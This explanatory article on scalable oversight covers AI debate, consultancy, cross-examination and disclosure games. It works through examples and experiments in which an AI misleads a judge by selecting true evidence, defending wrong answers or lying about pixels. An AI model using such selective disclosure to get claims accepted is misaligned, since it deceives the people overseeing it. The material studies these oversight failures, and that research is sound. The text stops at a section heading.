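# How people can check claims from a more capable AI: debate, interactive proofs and the selection of evidence

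## What is the problem, and which protocols have been proposed?

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. When someone asks such a system a question, it gives a claim and usually some evidence that it has chosen to support the claim, such as quotations, a calculation or a proof. Researchers have proposed several protocols, or sets of rules for who argues, who asks questions and who decides, that might still let a person tell true claims from false ones. The protocols draw on courtroom practice and on interactive proofs, a field that computer scientists founded in the 1980s to study how a weak party could check a powerful party's claims.

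Mathematicians faced many cases of this problem at once on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, on 372 open problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a result took roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average, while a human referee can easily spend months on one such paper. The next day the company withdrew three manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two needed.

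### What a machine can check

Around 45% of the papers came with some code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. The three withdrawn papers had none. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Readers of such a proof do not need to trust whoever wrote it.

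The reader still needs to know what statement the proof establishes. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 refutes the statement. An expert spots that quickly. But the company Axiom recently formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of pages, and the meaning of that formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them.

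Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's release, and for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves Corollary 5.4 of the same paper, and OpenAI never said otherwise. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%, and noted on October 10 that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

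Software has the same weakness. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents wrote verified programs that check the output of untrusted solvers. A person still has to trust a small core of tools and the specifications, which are formal descriptions of what the software should do. The paper concludes that people should now focus their attention on the specifications.

So even in the best case, a machine can check whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to judge whether that statement is the one people cared about. Most claims have no formal statement to prove. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give the example of a long legal contract drafted by an AI. Each passage is correct only if a competent person would judge it correct, and reading every passage takes more work than anyone wants to do. The protocols below are mostly for claims of this kind.

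### Terms

The *judge* is the person who decides whether to accept a claim, or a weaker AI standing in for that person. In an interactive proof, a powerful, untrusted *prover* argues for the claim and a limited *verifier* checks it. The protocol should have two properties. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted with high probability. *Soundness* means that the verifier accepts a false claim only with low probability, whatever the prover does. Either property is trivial to get alone, since a verifier that rejects every claim is perfectly sound and one that accepts every claim is perfectly complete.

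Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, quantify soundness and completeness. A review meets their standard if it accepts a false claim with probability at most δ and accepts a true claim from an honest AI with probability at least 1 − γ. In the classical theory, the verifier is an algorithm that carries out every check correctly, but people and AI judges make mistakes. *Trust but Verify* (2026) points out that a language model working near the limit of its competence may reject a good argument, which reduces completeness, or miss a flaw, which reduces soundness.

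The phrase "whatever the prover does" makes that definition stricter than a high average score in an experiment. If judges get 90% of questions right, that is an average over the arguments the participants happened to make, and it doesn't limit how often a cleverer or more dishonest prover could mislead the same judges.

A judge is *calibrated* if their confidence matches how often they are right, so that about 80% of the claims they give a probability of 80% are true. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) uses a scoring rule that rewards calibration. Judges stated a probability for each of two answers and received the base-2 logarithm of the probability they had put on the correct one. A judge who put 80% on an answer scored −0.32 if it was right and −2.32 if it was wrong. Under this rule, judges do best on average by reporting what they actually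 believe. Calibration doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a judge who says 50% for every pair of answers is calibrated but doesn't help identify the correct one.

The AI can have two kinds of advantage over the judge in these experiments. In an *information gap*, the AI has seen material that the judge has not. In a *capability gap*, both can see everything, but the AI reasons better about it. OpenAI's manuscripts present a capability gap, since every line of each proof is in print but few people can follow it. Most experiments on human judges instead create an information gap, because it is easy to hide a text from the judge. Michael and colleagues used science-fiction stories so that judges could not rely on what they already knew. Researchers hope that results from information gaps will also apply to capability gaps, but they may not. A genuine quotation can immediately give a judge the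 missing information, but a judge who cannot follow a proof gains little from seeing the right line of it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) argues that tests of these protocols should ideally cover capability gaps too, and adds tasks in mathematics, logic and coding in which the judge sees everything the AI sees.

### One claim under five protocols

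Suppose a town has a 400-page engineering report on an old bridge, and an AI claims that the report supports keeping the bridge open to trucks. The judge is a town official with half an hour to check the claim. Somewhere in an appendix, an engineer writes that the load test should be repeated in cold weather.

Under *curated evidence*, the AI picks, say, six passages, and a simple program can confirm that each one is in the report. The official reads them and decides. Because the AI alone chooses the passages, the official sees the appendix only if the AI includes it.

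In *consultancy*, the official can ask the AI questions, such as "Does anyone in the report advise against this?" The official now chooses the topics, but the AI still chooses which passages to quote, and an official who has never heard of cold-weather testing will not think to ask about it. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate. They assigned the consultant an answer to defend, which was wrong half of the time, and let the judge decide when to stop. Kenton and colleagues also ran an "open" version, in which the consultant picks the answer. This is close to everyday use of a chatbot, where one model defends its answer and a person who knows less asks follow-up questions. Zhang and colleagues make the same comparison.

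*Debate* adds a second AI, which argues that the report does not support the claim, or just attacks the first AI's case. In a *static* debate, the two AIs write out their arguments and quotations, and the official reads the finished text. The AIs have opposite interests and choose all the evidence, so the official sees the appendix only if the second AI finds it and gives it space.

An *interactive* debate lets the official take part. The version that Michael and colleagues ran is the most fully specified. The judge first records a probability for each answer. Both debaters then write opening statements without seeing each other's, and after that the judge and the debaters take turns. Each turn allows 750 characters, of which a debater may use up to 250 for verified quotations, so a round reveals at most about 1.8% of an average story. The judge can ask questions, tell a debater what still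 needs showing, and end the debate at any point. Every extra round costs the judge 0.05 points, which makes another question worth asking only if it is likely to teach enough. The debaters still choose every quotation. The judge's power lies in steering them and in deciding when to stop. (A small detail shows how much can leak: the judge received the two speeches together, because the dishonest debater often took longer to write.)

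In *cross-examination*, the second AI questions the first in front of the official. Suppose it asks whether the load test covered cold weather. If the first AI says no, it has conceded the point. If it says yes, the second AI can quote the appendix to contradict it. If it dodges, the official can see that, though they may not be able to tell a dodge from a fair qualification. The second AI chooses which part of the case to examine because, unlike the official, it has read the whole report and has a reason to find the weakest part.

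### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate between AIs as a safety method. Two AIs see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A human judge then reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, meaning one AI's gain is the other's loss, so each learns to maximize its own chance of winning. The judge asks no questions during the exchange, which makes this original version a static debate.

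Debate depends on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds is an empirical question, to be settled separately for each setting. If it does hold, they hope that both AIs will try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible in every Nash equilibrium of the game (a state in which neither AI could do better by changing only its own strategy). They also hope that ordinary training methods can come close to such an equilibrium, and that the resulting AIs will be about as capable as ones trained without any safety measures.

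"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the protocol with two AIs, Alice and Bob, debating where someone should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The possible points and counterpoints form a huge tree, and the debate follows one branch of it down to a statement that the judge can assess. The argument for trusting this branch is that each AI had a strong incentive to steer toward the other's weakest point. The paper compares this to Go, where a novice cannot evaluate a professional's move but can count the score at the end. If both players are strong, the score is some evidence about the moves that led to it. The paper supports the proposal with a theorem about idealized judges and a small experiment in which programs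 argued over an image while revealing a few pixels.

The paper lists many worries about its own proposal. One heading reads "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" The paper considers rewarding both AIs when both are honest, but rejects this because nobody has a definition of honesty to check against, and the two could then agree on a consistent pair of lies. Another worry is that judges will side with whatever they already believed. Following a single branch also may not work for conclusions that rest on many weak pieces of evidence, which might include the bridge decision if it depended on forty measurements, none of them decisive.

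Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two AIs of equal ability, one of which tells the truth. The objection about equal ability is easier to answer, since the 2018 design lets one model play both sides. The assumption that one AI is truthful describes the experiments better than the proposal. Experimenters usually assign one debater a wrong answer to defend so they can measure whether honesty wins. In the 2018 game, both AIs may give the same answer and neither has to lie. The incentives are supposed to make them truthful. As Chen and colleagues also say, this still depends on the premise that honesty wins, which nothing guarantees in a given setting.

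### Accepting an answer and training a model

Irving and colleagues remark that once training is over, the debate can stop after the second step, when the AI has stated its answer and before anyone argues. They use debate to produce the reward that trains the model. The town official would use it to decide whether to believe a particular claim about the bridge. Both uses appear in the literature under the same names, although they require different things of a judge.

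For a decision, the chance of error on the claim at hand is what counts. The official has about an hour to check it and can reject anything that stays unclear. Zhang and colleagues address this situation, in which a fixed model has already given its answer, a fallible person reviews it, and the answer is rejected if the review runs out of time.

Training requires a great many judgments, so each must take little effort. Irving and colleagues suggest training a second model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. Training can tolerate a judge who is wrong fairly often, provided the errors are random. A judge who is right 60% of the time is a poor guide to any single decision, but over many debates that judge still rewards true answers more than false ones. Systematic errors are more dangerous. A judge who is right 95% of the time and always falls for confident-sounding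 statistics may serve an official well enough, but a model in training will tend to learn to use such statistics.

Michael and colleagues designed consultancy to model a risk in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots in which people rate a model's outputs and the ratings become its reward. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful whether or not it is. Consultancy is a deliberately harsh version of this, because the consultant must defend the wrong answer half of the time. Kenton and colleagues added open protocols, in which the AI chooses its own side, to study a related risk. They test whether the judge accepts the AI's answer when the AI has chosen wrongly. If the judge does, training on its verdicts would reinforce the mistake.

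Neither experiment trained a model on the verdicts. Kenton and colleagues say that the theory of debate predicts accurate supervision only once the debaters have finished training against the judge, and they use judge accuracy with already-trained models as a stand-in for accuracy after that training.

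## How can true evidence mislead when the AI chooses what to show?

When the AI chooses the evidence, the six passages the bridge official reads can all be genuine and still leave out the engineer's remark about cold weather.

Economists call situations like this disclosure games. A *sender* holds evidence and wants a *receiver* to think well of something, such as a product, a defendant or a claim. The sender cannot forge evidence but may withhold it. Here the AI is the sender and the judge is the receiver. The best-known result about these games is that, under certain assumptions, the sender ends up showing all the evidence.

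### The unravelling argument

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. Suppose the engineers gave the bridge a single certified safety score, a whole number from 1 to 10, and the official considers all ten scores equally likely. The AI has the score and is trying to make the bridge seem as safe as possible to the official. It can show the score or withhold it.

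If the AI never showed its score, the official would guess the average, 5.5. An AI with a 6 or more would then do better to show its score. Once the official realizes this, silence means a score from 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so an AI with a 4 or a 5 gains by showing its score. Silence then means 1 to 3, with an average of 2, so an AI with a 3 shows its score too. That leaves 1 or 2, which the official reads as 1.5, so an AI with a 2 also shows its score. Only an AI with a 1 has no reason to do so, and the official reads its silence correctly. The official therefore learns the score without anyone forcing the AI to disclose it, by assuming that silence means the lowest score.

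The argument works only if the official knows that the score exists, that the AI has it, and which way the AI wants to push. Showing the score must also cost nothing, and the official must be able to take in everything the AI could show. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) treats unravelling as the benchmark of the disclosure literature and lists many cases where it fails. For example, restaurants have concealed hygiene grades, and food companies nutrition information, more than the argument predicts.

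Now suppose there is an even chance that the engineers never calculated a score. The official can't tell whether a silent AI is hiding a bad score or has none to show. In equilibrium, the official treats silence as a score of about 4.6, so the AI withholds a score of 4 or less and reveals a score of 5 or more. Ronald Dye's 1985 model of disclosure by companies works on this principle. The town official has the same difficulty with the appendix. If none of the six passages mentions cold weather, the AI may have left the remark out, or the report may contain no such remark.

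Because an official has limited attention, an AI may be allowed to show only six passages from 400 pages. Even an honest AI would then have to leave out nearly everything, so an official who assumed the worst about every missing page would never accept any claim.

Farina and colleagues separate two ways of withholding evidence. In *concealment*, the sender shows less than it could, say two passages when it had room for six, and the receiver can tell that it held something back. In *selection*, the sender fills all the available space with its most favorable evidence, so nothing appears to be missing. Most of the literature on disclosure is about concealment, but an AI that summarizes a long report will mostly be in a position to use selection.

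### Ten items of evidence, three of them shown

To see how much selection matters, suppose ten independent items of evidence bear on a claim. Each item favors the claim with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. The judge initially gives the claim a 50% chance of being true and has time to look at three items.

A judge who takes three favorable items at face value multiplies the odds in favor of the claim by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, for each one. Together they multiply the odds by 3.375, which raises the judge's confidence from 50% to 77%.

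Now suppose a partisan curator, an AI that tries to get the claim accepted whether or not it is true, looks at all ten items and shows the three most favorable. All three will be favorable whenever at least three of the ten are, which happens 98.8% of the time if the claim is true and 83.3% of the time if it is false. Seeing three favorable items therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 0.988/0.833, or about 1.19, and the judge should assign the claim a probability of 54%. If the curator had twenty items to choose from, that probability would be 50.1%.

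The judge learns a lot from the partisan's evidence only when the partisan runs short of favorable items. If a partisan with ten items has just two favorable ones and must show an unfavorable one as the third, the probability that the claim is true is only 8%. A judge who took the same three items at face value would put it at 60%. But the partisan has fewer than three favorable items only about 9% of the time.

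A judge who accepts whatever looks more likely than not will make the same decisions at 77% as at 54%, but the difference matters when a mistake would do serious harm. If the official wants to be at least 70% sure before letting trucks onto the bridge, taking the evidence at face value will lead them to open it most of the time. An official who understands the selection will never open it on a partisan's evidence, so the curator is useless even when the claim is true.

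The judge could instead pick the three items at random and go with the majority. Or an honest curator could look at all ten and show three from whichever side has more, tossing a coin if the split is five to five. With an honest curator, the judge does as well as if they had read all ten.

| Who chooses the three items | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
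| Partisan curator | 98.8% | 83.3% | 57.7% |
| The judge, at random | 64.8% | 35.2% | 64.8% |
| Honest curator | 73.3% | 26.7% | 73.3% |

The judge cannot tell the two curators apart from three favorable items, since both would show them. With either curator, the judge does best to accept the claim after three favorable items and otherwise reject it. The judge's accuracy is therefore an average of 73.3% with an honest curator and 57.7% with a partisan one, weighted by the probability of each. It exceeds the 64.8% from random picks only if the curator is honest more than about 45% of the time. With a pool of twenty items, this threshold rises only to 47%, because a larger pool makes the honest curator more useful and the partisan less useful.

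The break-even point is 45% if accepting a false claim is as bad as rejecting a true one. At that point, the judge accepts 58% of false claims when the curator picks the evidence and 35% when it is picked at random. Someone who mainly wants to avoid accepting false claims (soundness) should prefer random picks unless the curator is honest at least about 85% of the time.

Random picks look good here partly because all ten items carry equal weight and the judge can draw from the whole pool. The pages of the bridge report don't carry equal weight. If one sentence in an appendix settles the question, three random pages out of 400 will include it less than 1% of the time, and an honest curator would be far more useful. Proof theorists can rewrite some kinds of proof so that a few random checks would probably expose any error, but engineers don't write reports that way. Adding a rival curator who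 picked items against the claim would change the figures again.

### How well do people allow for selection?

The calculation assumes a judge who knows how the curator chose and can do the arithmetic. In 2023, Farina and colleagues tested whether people come close to this, using 414 students at Columbia University and New York University. Each pair of students had one sender and one receiver. A computer picked a red urn or a yellow urn with equal probability. Both urns held balls marked A, B, C or D. The red urn had 45% As, 25% Bs, 20% Cs and 10% Ds, and the yellow urn had 10% As, 20% Bs, 25% Cs and 45% Ds.

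The sender saw the color of the urn and the letters on N balls drawn from it, and could show up to K of them. The receiver saw the balls the sender showed and stated a probability that the urn was red. The sender earned more when this probability was higher, whatever the color of the urn. The receiver's chance of a prize depended on how accurate the guess was, under a scoring rule that made it best to report an honest belief. Senders could not fake a ball, and everybody knew N and K.

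Each student took part in one of six treatments, in which K was 1 or 3 and N was equal to K, 10 or 50. When N equals K, the sender can conceal balls but has no room for selection. Students kept the same role for 30 rounds with changing partners, and after each round both players saw the color of the urn and all the balls the sender could have shown. The analysis uses the last 15 rounds, when students had had time to learn.

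The composition of the urns determines how confident a receiver should be that the urn is red after seeing three As. If the sender drew only three balls, the receiver should be 99% confident. If the sender drew ten and always shows the best balls, that falls to 93%, because a red urn supplies at least three As 90% of the time and a yellow urn only 7% of the time. With fifty draws, a yellow urn supplies at least three As 89% of the time, so the receiver should be only 53% confident.

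So selection does not always make evidence worse. With three balls shown, the theory predicted that receivers would learn more when the sender chose from ten balls than when the sender had only three. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) had shown for a different kind of experiment that selection can make evidence more informative if the evaluator expects it and the noise in the data has the right shape. How much receivers learn in the urn game depends on how easily a sender could have found equally good evidence for a false claim. That is hard with ten balls and easy with fifty. It was also easy in the example with ten items, because each item was only slightly more likely to favor a true claim than a false one.

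Most senders behaved roughly as the theory predicts. When N equaled K, they showed only about two thirds of the balls they could have shown and hid the rest. When they had ten or fifty balls to choose from, they filled 95% to 100% of the places, mostly with their best balls. Farina and colleagues measure how much information got through as the correlation between the color of the urn and the receiver's guess, where 1 means perfect information and 0 means none. They also calculate how much an ideal receiver could have learned from the same senders.

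| Balls drawn | Balls the sender may show | Predicted correlation | Ideal receiver | Actual receivers | Average excess in guesses (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 11.7 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 5.3 |
| 50 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 12.1 |

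Receivers were more suspicious when the sender had more balls to choose from, but not suspicious enough. When the sender could show only one ball and it was an A, the average guess was 82% if that was the only ball drawn, which is exactly what the evidence justified. If the sender had fifty balls to choose from, the average guess fell to 64%. The right answer would have been almost exactly 50% if every sender had shown their best ball, and it was somewhat higher because some didn't. For messages of similar quality, receivers lowered their guesses by only about 64% to 80% as much as the senders' actual behavior justified.

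More surprisingly, Farina and colleagues conclude that receivers handle selection and concealment about equally badly, because the differences between the two kinds of error were mostly not statistically significant. When receivers saw no balls in the treatments without selection, their guesses were too high by 10 points with one ball and 15 points with three. When they saw a full set of selected balls, their guesses were 5 to 12 points too high. Selection still did more harm overall because it was far more common. Nearly every message was selected when senders had many balls to choose from, whereas receivers encountered concealment about a third of the time in the treatments that allowed only concealment.

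Farina and colleagues can account for both errors with a model in which some receivers reason correctly and the others are naive. A naive receiver takes the balls at face value and draws no conclusion from missing ones. Receivers had similar trouble in another laboratory experiment, reported in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*. When senders could disclose two attributes of something instead of one, they revealed more unfavorable information because they expected receivers to be more suspicious of missing information, but the receivers did not become more suspicious.

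Receivers in the urn game knew N, while the official has no idea how many passages in the report bear on trucks. They also found out after every round what the sender had left out, which someone who accepts an AI's claim may never learn. Both differences should make it harder to allow for selection outside the laboratory. But the participants were students playing an abstract game for about $30 each, whereas an engineer reading passages about a bridge might know enough to wonder about cold weather.

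A minority of senders, whom Farina and colleagues call "deception averse", showed their best balls when the urn was red but avoided misleading ones when it was yellow. With three balls shown, they made up 9% of senders when there were ten balls to choose from and 17% when there were fifty. With fifty, they earned an average of 51 points a round, compared with 65 for senders who played close to the theory. Because of them, an ideal receiver could have reached a correlation of 0.39 in that case, when the theory predicted 0.22. This result may not carry over to AI senders at all. If developers reward an AI for getting its claims accepted, training will tend to remove such restraint because it reduces the AI's reward.

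### Selected facts compared with lies

The urn experiment did not allow lying, so it did not test whether a sender who could lie would have done more damage. Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025) compared falsehoods with selected true facts in *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*. They used language models to write news articles with a positive or negative slant. Some articles used only selected facts from mainstream reporting, others exaggerated, and others contained fabrications. The researchers randomly assigned people to read different versions and then measured their feelings and opinions. The false articles had a large effect, but no larger than that of the articles that used selected true facts.

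CSSLab's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes what appears to be an earlier version of the study, with 503 participants recruited online. Several of these researchers worked at CSSLab, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. If the final sample was about that size, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for lies. The finding that lies had no larger effect is good evidence that selected facts can have a large effect by themselves, but it doesn't establish that the two effects are equal.

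An earlier pilot, *Investigating the Impact of Media Bias on News Readers* (Gardiner, Tohidi and Haider, 2024), shows how such articles are made. Its articles covered the Federal Reserve's interest rate rise of March 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 labeled each sentence in the real coverage as a fact, an opinion or a quotation, and as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers removed near-duplicates and then gave the model, for example, sixteen positive facts or sixteen negative ones to write from. They varied the framing separately, through the article's tone and quotations. Reading a single article with a slight bias in either selection or framing shifted people's views, and negative articles had more influence than positive ones.

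Other evidence on whether lies persuade better is mixed. In survey experiments reported in Allen's *Essays on Understanding and Combating Misinformation at Scale* (2024), false Facebook content about COVID vaccines lowered people's intention to get vaccinated more per exposure than accurate but skeptical content did. But the accurate content had about 50 times the total impact, because few people saw the falsehoods while articles about rare deaths after vaccination drew hundreds of millions of views. In the urn experiment, selection likewise did more harm than concealment mainly because receivers encountered it more often. By contrast, *Truth Wins* reports four experiments with people and language models, with 4,607 participants in all, in which messages meant to be true were more persuasive than messages meant to be false.

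People who want to persuade often choose to tell the truth. In *Why Don't People Lie More*, senders earned the same amount for convincing a receiver with a true video as with a false one, and 94% chose to record a true one.

Leaving out a single number can mislead readers. Penn Engineering gives the example of the most popular story on Facebook before the 2020 US election, about how military ballots, mostly votes for Donald Trump, had been found in the trash. The story was true, but the headline didn't mention that there were nine ballots, seven of them for Trump.

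These studies measure how much people's opinions change, not whether they become less accurate, so we can't use them to estimate how often a judge would accept a false claim. But they are good evidence that an AI doesn't need to lie to change someone's mind.

### What a rule against lying would leave open

An AI that never states a falsehood can still mislead people through the evidence it selects. The partisan curator in the ten-item example shows only true evidence, yet the judge accepts 83% of the false claims it supports. *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation* (Bull and Watson, 2018) reaches a related conclusion about courts. Genuine evidence may mislead a fact-finder when the party presenting it knows a lot compared with what the evidence seems to show at face value. An AI that has read all 400 pages and quotes six passages is in the same position as that party.

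Farina and colleagues point out that requiring senders to fill all the available space would also do almost nothing against selection, since senders with plenty of evidence fill it anyway. Showing more evidence can help, but only if the amount shown is large enough compared with the pool it is chosen from. When senders had ten balls to choose from, raising the number shown from one to three increased the correlation between the truth and receivers' guesses from 0.26 to 0.62. With fifty balls, the same change made no significant difference.

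A stricter rule would require the AI to describe the whole body of evidence, for instance by saying how many of the ten items favor the claim. If the count is truthful, the judge reaches 73.3% accuracy even when the AI is partisan, the same as with the honest curator. The unravelling argument also applies again, because the judge knows that the AI has read everything and could give the count, so a refusal suggests that the count is unfavorable to the AI's side.

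A count is harder to check than a quotation. A program can quickly confirm that a quotation is in the report, but to confirm that six of ten items favor a claim, someone has to find all ten and decide what each one shows. Farina and colleagues make the same point about nutrition labels and bond ratings, which compress a lot of evidence into a few figures. Those figures lose information, and they are useful only if someone can verify them. The bridge official would also need to know what to ask for. A truthful count could be dozens of passages for keeping the bridge open and one against, and that one might be the sentence about cold weather.

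## Does a second AI that also picks evidence correct the picture?

An obvious remedy for one-sided evidence is a second AI that picks evidence for the other side. In the earlier example, there are ten items, each with a 60% chance of pointing the right way. An advocate tries to get the judge to accept the claim, and a critic tries to get it rejected. Each may show the judge up to three items, and neither may argue.

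If between three and seven of the ten items favor the claim, the judge sees three items on each side. This happens 82% of the time whether or not the claim is true, so the judge learns nothing from it. Otherwise, one AI has fewer than three items to show. If the critic can show only two, for example, the judge can work out that the other eight favor the claim, which makes it 92% likely to be true. Overall, the judge is right 57.7% of the time, exactly as often as with the advocate alone. With six items picked at random, the judge would be right 68% of the time.

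The critic does reduce overconfidence. Three unfavorable items bring a judge who takes the evidence at face value from 77% back to 50%, which is correct. A cautious judge who understands the selection also benefits. The official who wanted to be 70% sure could never open the bridge on the advocate's evidence alone, but can now open it whenever the critic fails to find three unfavorable items. That happens for 17% of true claims and 1% of false ones. This benefit depends on a small pool, because with twenty items to choose from, both sides find enough items more than 99% of the time.

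### Evidence of unequal weight

A rival is more useful when some items matter much more than others. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyzes a game in which two debaters reveal true facts to a judge who takes them at face value and considers only a fixed number. If the facts are independent, each one raises or lowers the logarithm of the judge's odds, and each side does best to show its strongest facts. On that scale, the judge's error is the difference between the total weight of the evidence each side leaves out. When eight of the ten items favor the claim, the advocate leaves out five and the critic none, so such a judge ends up at 60% instead of 92%.

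If the answer depends almost entirely on a few facts, both sides will show them, and the remaining facts can't change it much. The critic would start by quoting the engineer's remark about cold weather, and the official would not need to know beforehand that such a remark might exist.

Kovařík and Carey also construct questions on which this kind of debate does badly. Suppose the bridge is safe only if twenty joints are all sound, and the judge treats each unseen joint as a coin toss. A dishonest critic only has to avoid revealing sound joints, which leaves the honest advocate to show all twenty. A dishonest debater can also stall by revealing an unlikely problem, which forces the opponent to use a turn revealing an equally unlikely fix. Kovařík and Carey suggest that if swapping the order of the speakers changes the result a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

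Economists have also found that rival sources have mixed effects. According to *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026), competition can restrain one source while leading the other into costly misreporting. A program that verifies quotations rules out fabricated ones, but an AI can still misdescribe what a quotation shows.

### The pixel game

Irving and colleagues tested two rival selectors on images of handwritten digits. As judges, they used small neural networks, one trained to recognize digits from six randomly chosen inked pixels and another from four. Given random pixels, the six-pixel judge was right 59.4% of the time and the four-pixel judge 48.2%.

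Two players saw the whole image. One claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing one inked pixel at a time. They could not lie about a pixel. At the end the judge compared only its scores for the two claimed digits, and the digit with the higher score won. The players were search programs that tried out 10,000 continuations before each move and could consult the judge during the search. For each image the liar tried all nine false digits and won if any of them succeeded.

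In another version, the liar did not have to name a digit. The judge chose among all ten, and the liar won if the judge chose any wrong one.

| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, liar not committed | Honest wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Commitment matters so much because it leaves the honest player only one false claim to refute. Suppose the image is a 7 and the liar has claimed it is a 1. The honest player only needs to reveal a pixel where a 1 would have no ink, such as the left end of the top stroke. If the liar has not committed, the same pixel leaves 2 and 3 open, and the liar can push the judge toward either. The honest player also benefits because every pixel, including those the liar reveals, comes from a real 7. Moving second gives either player a small edge. With six pixels and a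 committed liar, the honest player won 90.4% of games when moving second and 87.4% when moving first.

Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 looks like part of an 8, and a 4 like part of a 9. Players could reveal only inked pixels, so the honest player could not point to the blank space where an 8 would have had ink. Similarly, a debater who may only quote from a report has no passage to quote when the report fails to mention something.

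Irving and colleagues also built a version for people, in which two players argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. They can talk freely, but each may reveal only one pixel. If one player lies about a pixel, the other can reveal that pixel and win, so a player who lets a claim about a pixel pass in effect concedes it. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in informal games but did not run a formal experiment.

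The pixel results compare debate with randomly chosen pixels, but not with pixels all chosen by one adviser, so they don't show how much the second player contributed.

### One adviser or two?

A follow-up experiment in 2026 compared consultancy with debate. It used digits, pictures of clothing and small color photographs, each in an original and a statistically altered version. A grid divided each image into 36 cells, and the judge saw four of them. In consultancy, one AI named an answer and chose all four cells. In debate, a critic chose two of the four. Neither AI was required to lie. The first AI named whichever answer it expected to score best with the judge, and the main measure was how often that answer was right.

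The experiment also varied how hard the AIs optimized, using a method called quantilization. A quantilizer picks at random from its best few options. It plays at full strength when it can pick only the best option, and at random when it can pick any of them.

When the judge was trained only on random cells, accuracy under consultancy fell by 3 to 23 percentage points from the weakest consultant to the strongest, depending on the images. The strongest consultant could search all 58,905 sets of four cells for one that made the judge confident in a wrong answer. Accuracy under debate changed much less as both AIs became stronger, and with the strongest AIs it was 5 to 23 points higher than under consultancy.

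However, an AI that showed cells at random did nearly as well as debate. Its best strategy is to name the answer that the judge favors on average over all possible sets of cells. On the original digits, this answer was right 93.5% of the time, compared with 95.3% for full-strength debate and 90.4% for full-strength consultancy. With two equally capable debaters, debate was never more than 2.9 points ahead of the random method on any of the images. So the critic seems to have helped mainly by keeping the first AI away from rare sets of cells that fooled the judge. Random picks would do much worse on the bridge report, though.

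Debate's advantage over consultancy largely disappeared when the judge trained on evidence selected under the protocol itself. On the original digits, consultancy reached 94.4%, debates with one turn per side reached 93.3% to 94.1%, and debates with two turns per side reached only about 89%. These judges could see the first AI's answer, and they learned mostly to accept it but to score it lower when the cells exposed a lie.

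The follow-up therefore recommends training the judge, since debate may otherwise look good only because it compensates for errors that training would remove. The training should also match the decision the judge has to make. Judges trained to give a probability for each possible answer did well, but most of those trained only to say whether the first AI was right performed near chance.

Irving and colleagues kept their judge fixed on purpose, because training a judge together with the players requires knowing the true answers, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary. Their experiment therefore measures how well debate works with a judge who takes selected evidence at face value, while the other measures how well it works with a judge who has adapted to the selection. A human judge could get some practice at adapting on old cases with known answers, but it might not carry over to claims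 that nobody can check.

The timing of commitments was also more complicated than in 2018. If the critic must name an answer at the start and the first AI is right, the critic's best choice may be the same answer. Neither AI can then gain by showing the judge some cells rather than others. When this happened with judges who could not see the answers, their accuracy was 58%, slightly below the 61% from random cells, even though the first AI's answer was right 94% of the time in the shorter debates. The problem could not arise in the 2018 experiment because one player always had to lie. The follow-up suggests that the first AI should commit at the start and the critic only after all the cells are visible. The critic still has to back an answer, and the first AI has a reason to show cells that leave no other answer ahead.

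### A hostile selector as a test

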